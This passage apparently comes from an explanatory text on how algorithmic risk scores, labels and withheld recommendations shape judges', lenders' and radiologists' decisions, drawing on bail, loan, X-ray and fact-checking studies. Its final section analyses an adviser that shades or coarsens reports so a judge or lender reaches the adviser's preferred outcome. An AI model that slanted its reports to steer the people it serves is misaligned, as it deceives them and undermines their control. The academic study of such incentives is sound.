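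### Outcomes for the released only

An observer could perhaps learn more from what released defendants go on to do, but a judge never finds out whether the defendants he detained would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose an adviser correctly gives each of 100 defendants a score of 0.8. The judge releases the 50 who impress him, and 45 of them return. Of the 50 he detains, 35 would have returned. The true return rate for the whole group is 80%, but the recorded rate is 90% because it covers only the defendants he released. An adviser who relied on the record would raise the scores of all similar defendants, including those who make a bad impression.

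*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares New York's bail judges with an algorithm. A researcher can simulate detaining someone whom a judge released, because the outcome is known, but can't simulate releasing someone whom a judge detained. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the fact that cases go to judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others.

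Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. A stricter judge releases 70 of a similar 100, and nine of those 70 miss court. A researcher then uses the algorithm to pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and counts them as detained. If six of the remaining 70 missed court, the algorithm has done better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. The researcher doesn't have to guess how any of those 70 would have behaved, because the lenient judge released them all.

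This comparison doesn't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated those defendants' outcomes under different assumptions about how much the judges had seen that the data didn't include. In one policy simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures assume the algorithm makes the decisions itself, so they don't show what would happen if it only advised judges.

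A judge may also care about something other than what the algorithm predicts. He might accept more missed court dates to prevent violent crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities, which makes this explanation less likely. But Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that their comparison pools all the judges, so it is valid only if the judges weigh the two mistakes alike and have equally good private information.

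In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who see an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. For each judge, they compared the rate of misconduct by defendants (missed court dates and new arrests) with the rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she wants to release more or fewer people should match it on this measure, so the researchers didn't need to estimate her threshold. They did need to estimate how the people she detained would have behaved if released, which they extrapolated from the results of judges with different release rates.

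They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, and nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding at random. Yet the two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so someone who saw only their decisions would have had trouble telling them apart.

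The difference between the more and less skilled judges seems to come from how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues found, for example, that the less skilled judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The more skilled judges said in a survey that they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and money.

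### Why average outcomes don't reveal a threshold

A judge may not have a high threshold even if nearly all the defendants he releases come back, because the return rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. In the example of the three judges, suppose the reports are honest and defendants' true chances of returning are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. The released defendants then return 95% of the time on average, although the cut point is 0.9 and two of the judges have a threshold of 0.75.

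The gap between a judge's threshold and the average compliance rate of the defendants he releases can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose a judge releases anyone with at least a 0.75 chance of complying. In one group, half the defendants have a 0.6 chance and half have a 0.8 chance. In another, half have a 0.6 chance and half have a 0.95 chance. He releases the better half of each group, and 80% of those released from the first group comply, compared with 95% from the second. A researcher who treated these averages as thresholds would wrongly conclude that he demanded more from the second group.

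Averages can also conceal bias, as *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) notes in discussing searches of drivers. Suppose the judge requires a 0.75 probability of return from one group, whose members are at 0.6 or 0.9, and 0.85 from another, whose members are at 0.8 or 0.9. He detains the people at 0.8, whom he would have released if they had belonged to the first group. The averages don't reveal this, because released defendants return 90% of the time in both groups.

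Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) show in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that even the rate of decisions and their success rate together may not reveal the thresholds behind them. In their hypothetical example, police search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches. For blue drivers, the figures are 64% and 44%. Police could produce these figures by searching red drivers at a 30% chance of contraband and blue drivers at 35%, which is biased against red drivers. If the risks of blue drivers are more spread out, police could produce the same figures with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which is biased against blue drivers.

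Simoiu and colleagues developed a test that estimates the thresholds and the spread of risks together, and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest police departments. They found that simply comparing success rates gave misleading results in practice. Their test requires assumptions about the shape of the risk distribution and how risks vary between races and departments, because otherwise many different thresholds would fit the same data.

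When cases go to judges at random, a researcher can try to isolate the defendants near the threshold. Suppose one judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, of whom six miss court. A slightly more lenient colleague releases 85 of a similar 100, of whom eight miss court. If the second judge released the same kinds of people as the first plus five more, two of those five missed court, so defendants at the margin return 60% of the time. But Angelova and colleagues note that this assumption effectively requires the judges to be equally skilled at predicting misconduct. And even a perfect version of this calculation would give 0.9 for all three of the distorting, strict and biased judges, because a defendant at each judge's cut point has a true 0.9 chance of compliance.

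### Finding mistakes without knowing the threshold

Rambachan asks whether any threshold could account for a judge's decisions. A judge who has accurate beliefs and follows a threshold releases only people whose risk he puts at or below some limit and detains only people at or above it. In every category of defendant, the average risk is then at most the limit among those he releases and at least the limit among those he detains. This is true even if he has private information, which can only change who falls on each side. So if the people he releases from one category miss court more often than the people he detains from another would have, he is making systematic mistakes.

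This test can separate the strict judge from the distorting judge if both also notice something in court. Suppose again that a good sign doubles the odds that a defendant will comply, a bad sign halves them, and the adviser's reports are honest. The strict judge combines the report and the sign correctly, so he never releases anyone whose risk is above 10% or detains anyone whose risk is below it.

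The distorting judge misreads the report but reads the sign correctly. When a defendant reported at 0.7 shows a good sign, the judge estimates just over 0.75 and releases him, although the true risk is 18%. When a defendant reported at 0.95 shows a bad sign, the judge estimates 0.69 and detains him, although the true risk is 9.5%. No single threshold on the true risk could produce both decisions, because the judge releases the riskier defendant and detains the safer one.

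To detect this, a researcher needs limits on how many of the detained defendants would have missed court. Without them, the judge might have had perfect private information, and everyone he detained might have missed court. The random assignment of cases can supply these limits. The distorting judge detains about 35 of every 100 defendants reported at 0.95, and about two of the 65 he releases miss court. Suppose a colleague releases 97 of a similar 100, and four of them miss court. Even if the other three would all have done so, the total would be at most seven in 100. Subtracting the two absences among those the distorting judge released leaves at most five among the 35 he detained, or 14%. Since he released people with an 18% risk from the other category, he has made a mistake. If the colleague had released only 95, with the same four absences, the limit would have been seven in 35, or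 20%, and the judge might have been right.

The researcher also has to assume that some features of a defendant don't affect how bad the judge thinks each mistake is. If every feature could affect this, each category could have its own threshold, and nearly any pattern of decisions could be consistent with accurate beliefs. For example, a judge may be stricter about violent felonies than the risk of absence justifies, as New York's printed cut-offs are, simply because he thinks the charge matters. A researcher can allow for this by comparing only defendants with similar charges.

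Allowing the threshold to depend on a defendant's group can also hide the biased judge's bias. A researcher who allows this can compare only members of the same group, and there the biased judge's decisions are identical to the strict judge's. He may be able to detect the bias if he assumes that the threshold is the same for every group, but he can't determine from the data which assumption is right.

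Rambachan (2024) applied the test to New York judges' decisions from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. The true share could be higher, because errors in judging risk can be too small to violate the limits.

The judges' beliefs differed too little between defendants with predictably low risk and those with predictably high risk. The distorting judge makes the same kind of error. If the true odds of compliance are 4 for one type of defendant and 1/4 for another, a ratio of 16, he believes they are 2 and 1/2, a ratio of only 4. Rambachan can estimate bounds on such underreaction by comparing two types of defendant for whom the judge has the same threshold, because the threshold then cancels out. But if the judge is too pessimistic about both types to the same degree, that error also cancels out, and the researcher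 still can't distinguish it from a stricter threshold.

Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who made these mistakes. The measure was a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, under the least favourable assumptions about the missing outcomes. When the algorithm decided only for the defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, the results were never worse than the judges' and were up to 20% better. Under some weightings of the two harms, the results were up to 25% worse if the algorithm decided for every defendant.

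## Showing the judge a score or only a yes-or-no recommendation

An adviser who has a score can pass it on or reduce it to a label, "release" or "detain". If the judge reasons perfectly and shares the adviser's aims, reducing it never helps. A judge who receives a score of 0.82 can see that it is above a threshold of 0.75, so he can follow any rule that uses only the label, and he may find a better one.

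The statistician David Blackwell gave this argument its general form in 1953. Signal A is more informative than signal B if someone who had only A could produce B from it, by merging some of its values or adding random noise. Anyone who reasons correctly then does at least as well with A as with B, however bad each kind of mistake is. A score is more informative than any label based on it, but with two labels, neither may be more informative than the other. Nobody can turn a label that splits defendants at 0.6 into one that splits them at 0.8, or the reverse, so the better label depends on the judge's threshold.

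### When a label loses nothing

A yes-or-no recommendation is as useful to the judge as the score if the adviser knows everything the judge knows and has the same threshold. "Release" then means that the defendant's chance of complying is at least 0.75, which is all the judge wants to know.

When the judge's threshold differs from the adviser's, a yes-or-no recommendation can leave out much of the information the judge needs. Suppose defendants' true chances of complying are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the adviser recommends release at 0.75 or above. The recommended defendants comply 87.5% of the time on average. A judge with a threshold of 0.85 therefore releases them all, including those between 0.75 and 0.85, whom he would have detained if he had seen their scores. A judge with a threshold of 0.9 detains them all, but with the scores he would have released those at 0.9 or above, who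 are a fifth of all defendants.

The label also shows only which side of the threshold a defendant is on. If the jail fills up, or supervised release becomes available, the judge needs to know how far each defendant is from the threshold, and he can't work that out from the label.

### When the judge has information of his own

McLaughlin and Spiess use an example in which the judge and the algorithm each have half of the relevant information. The judge sees a number H, and the algorithm uses a number M. Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Both measure danger, so lower numbers are better for the defendant here. Releasing him is harmful exactly when H + M is at least 1. The expected losses below are not in their paper, but follow from their set-up if a needless detention counts as a loss of 1 and a harmful release as a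 loss of 3, as for the bail judge.

Without advice, the judge knows only H. Release goes badly if M is at least 1 − H, which happens with probability H. He tolerates a risk of 0.25, so he releases defendants with H up to 0.25. Their average risk is 0.125, and each bad release is a loss of 3, so his expected loss per released defendant is 3 × 0.125 = 0.375. Among those he detains, the average chance that release would have gone well is 0.375, and each such mistake is a loss of 1. His expected loss is therefore 0.375 per defendant in both groups, and so 0.375 overall.

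Now suppose the algorithm recommends release when M is at most 0.5 and detention otherwise. After "release", defendants with H below 0.5 are certain to be safe. Above that, the risk rises steadily from 0 to 1, reaching 0.25 at H = 0.625, so the judge releases everyone with H up to 0.625. After "detain", defendants with H of 0.5 or more are certain to turn out badly. Below that, the risk rises from 0 to 1 as H goes from 0 to 0.5, so the judge releases only those with H up to 0.125. Under either recommendation, the outcome is now certain for half the defendants, who add nothing to the judge's loss. The other half present the same problem as before, with an expected loss of 0.375, so his overall loss is half as large, at 0.1875.

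With the full score, the judge adds H and M and always decides correctly, so his loss is 0. A signal with K equal bands gives a loss of 0.375/K, or 0.125 with three bands. The yes-or-no label has two bands, so it provides half the benefit of the full score.

In this example, the judge often overrides the label, detaining 37.5% of the defendants recommended for release and releasing 12.5% of the others. These overrides correctly use what he knows. A court that counted them as failures to follow advice would discourage him from using that knowledge, which is what makes the combination of judge and label work.

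### The best recommendation is not the best decision

If the algorithm decided alone, it would release defendants with M up to 0.25, for the same reason that a judge deciding alone releases defendants only up to H = 0.25. But if it recommends to the judge what it would do itself, splitting the cases at 0.25, the judge's expected loss is 0.234, compared with 0.1875 for a split at 0.5.

The label changes the decision only for defendants about whom the judge is unsure. With a split at 0.25, these are the defendants with H between about 0.19 and 0.81. He releases anyone lower and detains anyone higher, whatever the label. Of the defendants with M exactly at the split, a quarter would turn out badly, but the share is only a tenth among those for whom the label matters, because the judge detains most of the dangerous ones whatever the label. The algorithm can therefore recommend release more often.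 With a split at 0.5, the share among defendants at the split for whom the label matters is exactly a quarter, which is the risk the judge tolerates.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found that partial adherence does not change the best advice for one-off decisions. It does change the best advice here, because the judge departs from the advice for good reasons that vary from case to case, rather than at a fixed rate.

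### Labels that change what the judge wants

So far the judge has treated the label purely as information. McLaughlin and Spiess are mainly concerned with a judge who also minds a mistake more if he made it by going against a recommendation. One reason they give is that he may face an audit or public criticism if he releases someone against advice and it goes badly, whereas nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved. The other is that people tend to mind losses more than they value equal gains, and a judge may measure his losses against what would have happened if he had followed the recommendation.

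Suppose the judge faces an extra penalty of 4 for a harmful release after a "detain" label. His loss from such a release is then 7 instead of 3, so the risk he tolerates for defendants with that label falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Equivalently, his threshold for their probability of compliance rises from 0.75 to 0.875. He now releases them only if H is at most 0.0625. If society's loss from a harmful release is still 3, its expected loss rises from 0.1875 to about 0.195.

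That harm is small compared with the benefit of a useful label. Even if the judge feared blame so much that he never overrode "detain", the loss would be only 0.219, far below the 0.375 without advice. The penalty does more harm when the label is uninformative. If M were unrelated to the outcome, a "detain" label would still make the judge stricter, and the expected loss for defendants with that label would rise from 0.375 to 0.406. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every recommendation rule is worse than giving no advice.

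One remedy they propose is to use the distorting label less often. In this example that barely helps, since the best split moves only from 0.50 to 0.52, which reduces the loss by 0.0003.

### Giving no recommendation in the middle

Their other remedy is to add a third output, "no recommendation", for cases when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. The judge then knows that M is somewhere in the middle and decides using his own information, without fear of contradicting a recommendation.

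With the penalty of 4, the best rule recommends release for M up to 0.34 and detention above 0.68, and makes no recommendation in between. The expected loss falls from 0.195 to 0.128. For a judge who feels no penalty, a third output reduces it from 0.1875 to 0.125. The improvement is slightly larger for the judge who feels the penalty, as McLaughlin and Spiess predict, but nearly all of it comes from the extra information that three outputs provide. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that, if there is no penalty when the algorithm makes no recommendation, some rule with three outputs does at least as well as the judge alone and as the algorithm alone.

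An adviser that shows the full score has less reason to add a label, since the label adds no information to the score and may distort the judge's decision. But a judge can read a recommendation into the score, as a doctor may feel obliged to order a test when a patient's risk score is high. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding the score in borderline cases.

In another of their examples, the risk is the average of H and M, and either mistake counts as a loss of 1. Suppose a judge takes an M above 0.5 as advice to detain, and feels an extra penalty of 2 for a harmful release. He then detains every defendant with M above 0.5, whatever he has observed himself. The same kind of calculation as before shows that this adds about 0.021 to the expected loss. If the algorithm withholds M whenever it is between about 0.29 and 0.71, the added loss falls to 0.007. For a judge who felt no penalty,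 the same policy would increase the expected loss by 0.003. Withholding M therefore makes sense only if the adviser knows that judges are reacting to more than the information it carries.

### Judges who misread the score

Coarsening can also help a judge who doesn't fear blame but misunderstands probabilities. The distorting bail judge, for example, reads a reported 0.9 as 0.75, so if he sees honest scores, he wrongly detains everyone who scores between 0.75 and 0.9. If defendants' true chances are again spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, these mistakes add 0.09 to the expected loss per defendant.

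The adviser could instead tell the judge only whether a defendant is above or below 0.8, and that 90% of those above it comply. The 90% is accurate because their chances of complying are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1. If the judge distorts the 90% in the usual way, he reads it as 0.75 and releases them all. He now wrongly detains only those between 0.75 and 0.8, and the added loss falls to 0.01. A split at 0.75 would have failed, because 87.5% of the defendants above it comply, and he would have read that as about 0.73 and detained everyone.

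Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, develop this idea for a wide range of errors in reasoning. They confirm that revealing the whole score is best for someone who reasons correctly. Someone who misreads the score makes the wrong choice at some scores, and the adviser can merge these with neighbouring scores at which he makes the right one. This adviser never reports anything false, unlike the exaggerating advisers in the earlier examples. If the adviser also knew the person's own view of each case, a suitable yes-or-no split would always be better than the full score.

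An adviser usually doesn't know this. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that the best single split is then close to the cutoff the algorithm would use if it decided alone. This holds only if small changes in the split hardly affect who follows the label, and the people for whom it matters resemble everyone else. McLaughlin and Spiess's example violates the second condition, so its best split was 0.5, not 0.25.

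### The experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their proposal on about 150 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years in the field. The specialists saw simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, whose records showed whether each applicant had repaid on time. They earned ten cents for each correct approval or refusal, so a wrong approval cost them as much as a wrong refusal, and the right threshold was 0.5. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order.

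| What the specialist learned about the algorithm's score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Whether it was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |
| The full score | 69.8% |

Specialists who saw the split at 50% were 4 points more accurate than those who saw the full score and 6 points more accurate than those who saw no advice. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the full score. The difference between the full score and no advice was not statistically significant.

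The splits at 30% and 70% were placebos to test whether any simple message would help. They were 5.0 and 7.2 points below the split at 50%, and did about as well as no advice. A specialist who learns that a score is above 30% still doesn't know whether it is above 50%, so he has to rely on his own reading of the application.

The algorithm had access to everything in the application, and once its score was known, the specialists' own impressions did not help to predict repayment. Following the score would have been right 82% of the time, so even in the best condition the specialists' own judgement reduced accuracy by about 8 points. Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a well-placed label can get people to follow an algorithm they ought to follow, but not that the label would help people who have good reasons to depart from the algorithm.

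Specialists also differed in what they wanted from the algorithm and what suited them. When they could choose, 69 asked for the full score, 45 for a yes-or-no signal and 35 for no help. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from the specialists' past decisions that about 45% of them would do better with a different split, and that choosing a split for each person would raise average accuracy by a further 2.5 points. These are predictions from their model, not results of the experiment.

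### Radiologists who know more than the algorithm

Radiologists are a harder case because they often have information the algorithm lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an algorithm's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm did not use. Five experienced chest specialists provided the standard of comparison.

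The clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' assessments and the standard by 4%. The algorithm's probabilities brought no improvement on average, although the algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' assessments moved towards its probabilities, but this helped mainly when the algorithm gave a condition a probability near zero, and it made the assessments worse when the algorithm's prediction was uncertain. The probabilities also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

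Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. Radiologists gave the algorithm too little weight, and they treated its assessment as independent of their own although both came from the same image. In their model, only the second error can make decisions worse, because a radiologist who gives the algorithm too little weight still moves in the right direction. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in people who have it. The shadow raises the odds from 1 to 4 to even, a probability of 50%. If the algorithm's score reflects the same shadow and the radiologist counts it as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 80%.

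The harm from uncertain probabilities is a reason to withhold them, much as McLaughlin and Spiess propose for a different reason. But radiologists may know something from the clinical history that should overrule a label, which is a reason not to push them into following it. A split that helped the loan specialists by making them defer could do harm in radiology.

### A score that fits the judge's own confidence

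Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez showed in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that when the judge has private information, the best decision can change from yes to no as a calibrated score rises. In the earlier example, a score of 0.8 was a worse sign than 0.7 for defendants who impressed the judge.

Blackwell's principle still holds, because a judge who knew the compliance rate for every combination of score and impression would make the best possible use of the score. With equal numbers of defendants in the four combinations and losses of 1 and 3, his expected loss would be 0.45. But few judges would guess that a higher score could be a bad sign. A judge who assumes that higher is always better does best by detaining only the unimpressive defendants scored at 0.7, which gives an expected loss of 0.50.

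Regrouping the defendants can solve this problem, although merging scores can't. Suppose the judge records his impression before he sees any advice, and the adviser then reports the compliance rate among defendants with the same score and the same impression. The reports become 0.9 and 0.5 for those who had scored 0.7, and 0.7 and 0.9 for those who had scored 0.8. The judge can now release everyone at 0.75 or above and get the lower loss of 0.45. Scores that are right on average within each such group are called multicalibrated. They require more detail from the adviser and some record of what the judge thinks.

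Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the idea in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In their experiment, 703 people played an online card game with help from an AI model. The researchers varied how closely the model's confidence values matched the players' own confidence, and people made better decisions when the match was closer. Adjusting the values towards multicalibration improved both the match and the decisions. A card game lets researchers control what each player knows, which they could not do with a judge's impressions in a courtroom.

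### Measuring what people do with each score

An adviser choosing between a score, a label and silence cannot test every option, because there are endless ways to divide a scale into labels. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) instead show people calibrated probabilities and measure V(x), the share of cases people get right when the reported probability is x. They can then use V to predict the accuracy of any other message from the average probability it conveys.

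Whether an adviser should merge scores depends on the shape of V. Suppose the adviser replaces two equally common scores, 0.2 and 0.4, with a single message of 0.3. If V is a straight line between them, accuracy at 0.3 is the average of accuracy at 0.2 and 0.4, so merging doesn't change average accuracy. If V curves upwards, like a bowl, accuracy at 0.3 is lower than that average, and the adviser should keep the scores separate. If V curves downwards, merging them improves accuracy. This could happen if people stop looking for their own evidence once they see a confident score.

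The method assumes that people respond only to the probability a message conveys, not to its wording or the range of cases behind it. A judge who fears blame for overruling the word "detain" violates that assumption. The loan specialists might too, because their information overlapped heavily with the algorithm's.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the method to fact-checking. In their first experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, with the help of probabilities from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. V curved upwards, which meant people should see the full probability. But it was close to three straight lines, so a "stoplight" with three bands should do nearly as well. The researchers then tested this prediction and others on new participants.

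| What happened to each statement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| A person decided, without the model's assessment | 68.9% |
| A person decided, with one of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| A person decided, with the full probability | 72.3% |
| The model decided clear cases; a person decided the rest without its assessment | 74.7% |
| The model decided clear cases; a person decided the rest with the full probability | 74.9% |

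All the predictions from the first experiment were within 1.6 points of these results. The largest error was for people who had no assessment from the model. They did better than predicted, probably because statements the model was confident about were also easier for people.

The three-band signal split the scale at 0.40 and 0.68, and the fact-checkers saw the average probability for the band (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81). They did as well with this signal as with the full probability, but not clearly better, whereas the loan specialists did better with two bands than with the full score. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The fact-checkers could look things up and had useful information of their own. They also received every message as a number, while the loan specialists saw "Yes" or "No", which is easier to take as an instruction. Neither experiment varied these features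 separately, so it is unclear which one matters.

Both groups gave too much weight to their own views, but the fact-checkers' error was mainly overconfidence in what they had found themselves. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They gave the model's probability about the right weight, so an adviser can't correct this kind of error just by earning more trust.

### Referring the middle cases

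The most accurate fact-checking rules used two cut-offs and sent only the cases between them to a person. They decided the other cases automatically, whereas under McLaughlin and Spiess's "no recommendation" the judge still decides every case.

The cut-offs come from the same comparison of costs as for supervised release. Suppose a full hearing costs 0.3 per defendant and always reveals whether he would comply. The hearing is worthwhile when release and detention would both cost more than 0.3, which is when the defendant's chance of complying is between 0.3 and 0.9. The court would release defendants above that range and detain those below it without a hearing. The better of these two immediate decisions costs at most 0.75, at the old threshold of 0.75, so a hearing that cost more than this would never be worthwhile.

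A real review is less reliable than this, and its value depends on what the reviewer can add. In the first fact-checking experiment, people did better than the model when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, but outside that range they would have done better to follow it. At 0.5, where the model could do no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. Letting the model decide the cases outside the range and people decide the rest, shown its full probability, was 1.6 points more accurate than letting the model decide everything. Showing people the probability in these cases added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, because an uncertain probability gave them little information.

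The radiology experiment led to a similar conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that most patients should get a diagnosis from either a radiologist or the algorithm, and few from a radiologist who has seen the algorithm's probabilities. They add that many more patients would benefit from combining the two if radiologists used the probabilities correctly.

The range worth referring to people also shrinks as algorithms improve. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* estimates that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best rule would still send some statements to people, but far fewer. That rule would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide every statement.

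Some institutions cannot let an algorithm decide the clear cases. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe the automated systems of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". The lender still has to check the documents and make the final decision, and remains liable if it sells on a loan that breaks the rules, even if the system recommended approval. "Approve" and "Ineligible" are therefore only advice to the lender, who can give them too much or too little weight, as with any other label.

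## When the judge knows the adviser wants a different outcome

Exaggerated advice works only while the judge keeps responding to it the same way. If he learns that the adviser has been correcting his decisions, he can change how he reads its reports, and the adviser can then change its reports again. Xu and Dean examine where this leads in the last part of their paper.

### Each side undoes the other's correction

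The judge now reads probabilities correctly (γ = 1), but he consciously wants a better outcome for some people than the adviser does. Xu and Dean's example is a loan officer who believes that women should get more loans. Suppose he wants to treat every woman as if her odds of repaying were twice what they are (δ = 2), while the adviser wants loan terms that match her true chance of repaying, m.

The adviser and the officer take turns adjusting to each other. The adviser first reports the true odds, and the officer doubles them. The adviser then halves the odds before reporting them, so the officer's doubling only brings him back to the true odds. When he realises this, he multiplies the reported odds by four, which gives him double the true odds again. The adviser responds by dividing the true odds by four. The table shows this for two women, one with a 0.5 chance of repaying and one with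 a 0.8 chance.

| Turn | Who adjusts | Report for m = 0.5 | Decision | Report for m = 0.8 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | officer | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | adviser | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | officer | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 4 | adviser | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | officer | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 6 | adviser | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Whoever adjusted last gets the decision they want, but the reports keep falling. At its tenth correction, the adviser divides the odds by 1,024. If it rounds to whole percentages, it reports 0% for every woman whose true chance of repaying is below about 84%. Xu and Dean show that, in the limit, the adviser reports 0 for everyone who is not certain to repay, and the officer gives the best terms to anyone with a report above 0.

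With unrounded numbers, each true value has its own report, so the officer could recover m at every turn. Both sides also consider only the current turn. An adviser that looked ahead would see that any scheme with a separate report for each value lets the officer work out m and act on it as he prefers.

### Why only intervals survive

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different aims. Economists call such advice cheap talk, because the sender can say anything without penalty. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing only its own rule, the sender reveals, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the true value.

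Suppose applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For an applicant whose chance is m, the adviser wants the decision y to equal m, the lender wants it to equal m + 0.05, and each loses the square of the distance from what they want. If the lender believed exact reports, the adviser would understate every figure by 0.05, so the lender can't believe them. If the adviser names only an interval, the lender chooses its midpoint plus 0.05. For the adviser to have no reason to name the wrong interval, a chance on the boundary between two intervals must be equally far from the lender's two decisions. Each interval must therefore be shorter than the one below it by 0.2, which is four times the 0.05 difference between what the adviser and the lender want.

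Three intervals can meet this condition. Their lengths, from the bottom of the scale up, are 8/15, 5/15 and 2/15, and the lender's decisions are about 0.32, 0.75 and 0.98. Four intervals would not fit, because even if the shortest had almost no length, the others would need lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. The intervals are narrowest at the top because the adviser wants lower decisions than the lender does, so the lender has less reason to doubt it when it speaks well of an applicant.

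The same calculation allows up to seven intervals when the bias is 0.01, two when it is 0.1, and only one when it is 0.25 or more. With one interval, the adviser says the same thing about everyone. Xu and Dean write that the largest possible number of intervals is "nondecreasing" in the bias, but this must be a slip. They explain in the next sentence that advice is more informative when the two sides' aims are closer, which requires that the number never rise as the bias grows.

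Such an uninformative equilibrium exists at any bias, since a lender who ignores all reports gives the adviser no reason to make them useful. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they could choose before the adviser learned the facts. Their theorem that interval equilibria exist is right, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in its proof and published a corrected one. Xu and Dean's proof follows the original argument, so it presumably needs the same correction. They apply the theorem only away from the ends of the scale, because doubling the odds changes nothing at 0 or 1, so the two sides agree there.

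In the example with a bias of 0.05, three intervals reduce the lender's expected loss from 0.083 without advice to 0.016, and leave the adviser with a loss of 0.018. If the adviser always told the truth and the lender believed it, the lender's loss would be zero and the adviser's would be 0.0025. Both would be better off, but the adviser can't credibly promise to be honest, because it would want to break that promise for every applicant.

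### Why yes-or-no advice can survive disagreement

Suppose the judge can only release or detain, and defendants' true chances of complying are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The adviser wants the judge to release anyone whose chance is a or above. The judge knows this, and his own threshold is t. Because his expected loss from each decision is linear in the chance of complying, he needs to know only the average chance among defendants about whom the adviser sends the same message.

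The adviser says "release" when m is at least a, and "detain" otherwise. Defendants in the first group comply with an average probability of (1 + a)/2, and those in the second with an average of a/2. The judge therefore follows both messages if

a/2 ≤ t ≤ (1 + a)/2.

The adviser has no reason to lie, because each message gets the decision the adviser wants. An adviser with a threshold of 0.75 always gets its way with a judge whose threshold is between 0.375 and 0.875. Smith works through this problem in *Cheap Talk*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, for a judge with a threshold of 0.5, who follows both messages whenever the adviser's threshold is between 0 and 1. The slides don't give the condition for other judge thresholds, but it follows from the same steps.

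A disagreement that prevents all communication about a continuous decision can therefore leave the adviser in full control of a binary one. Suppose a judge wants y = m + 0.25 and releases when y is at least 0.75, so he wants to release anyone whose true chance is at least 0.5. If he were setting a continuous decision, a bias of 0.25 would mean that he could not believe anything the adviser told him. But when he chooses between release and detention, an adviser with a threshold of 0.75 gets exactly the decisions it wants.

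The reason is that the two sides disagree about every applicant in the continuous case but only about some defendants in the binary one. Both want to detain anyone who scores below 0.5 and release anyone above 0.75. The judge wants to release the people in between, but the adviser groups them with everyone below 0.5. The group's average score is only 0.375, so the judge detains them all. If a needless detention and a harmful release are equally bad, his expected loss is 0.31 with this slanted advice, 0.25 with exact scores and 0.50 with no advice. He therefore does best to follow this advice, even though he knows the adviser wants a different outcome in a quarter of all cases.

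The adviser keeps this control only if it gives no more than a yes or no for people in the "detain" group. If it had a separate message for those between 0.5 and 0.75, the judge would release them, so the adviser would stop using that message. It could give exact figures for people above 0.75 without changing any decision, but the judge would have no reason to trust those figures, since any figure that leads to release serves the adviser equally well.

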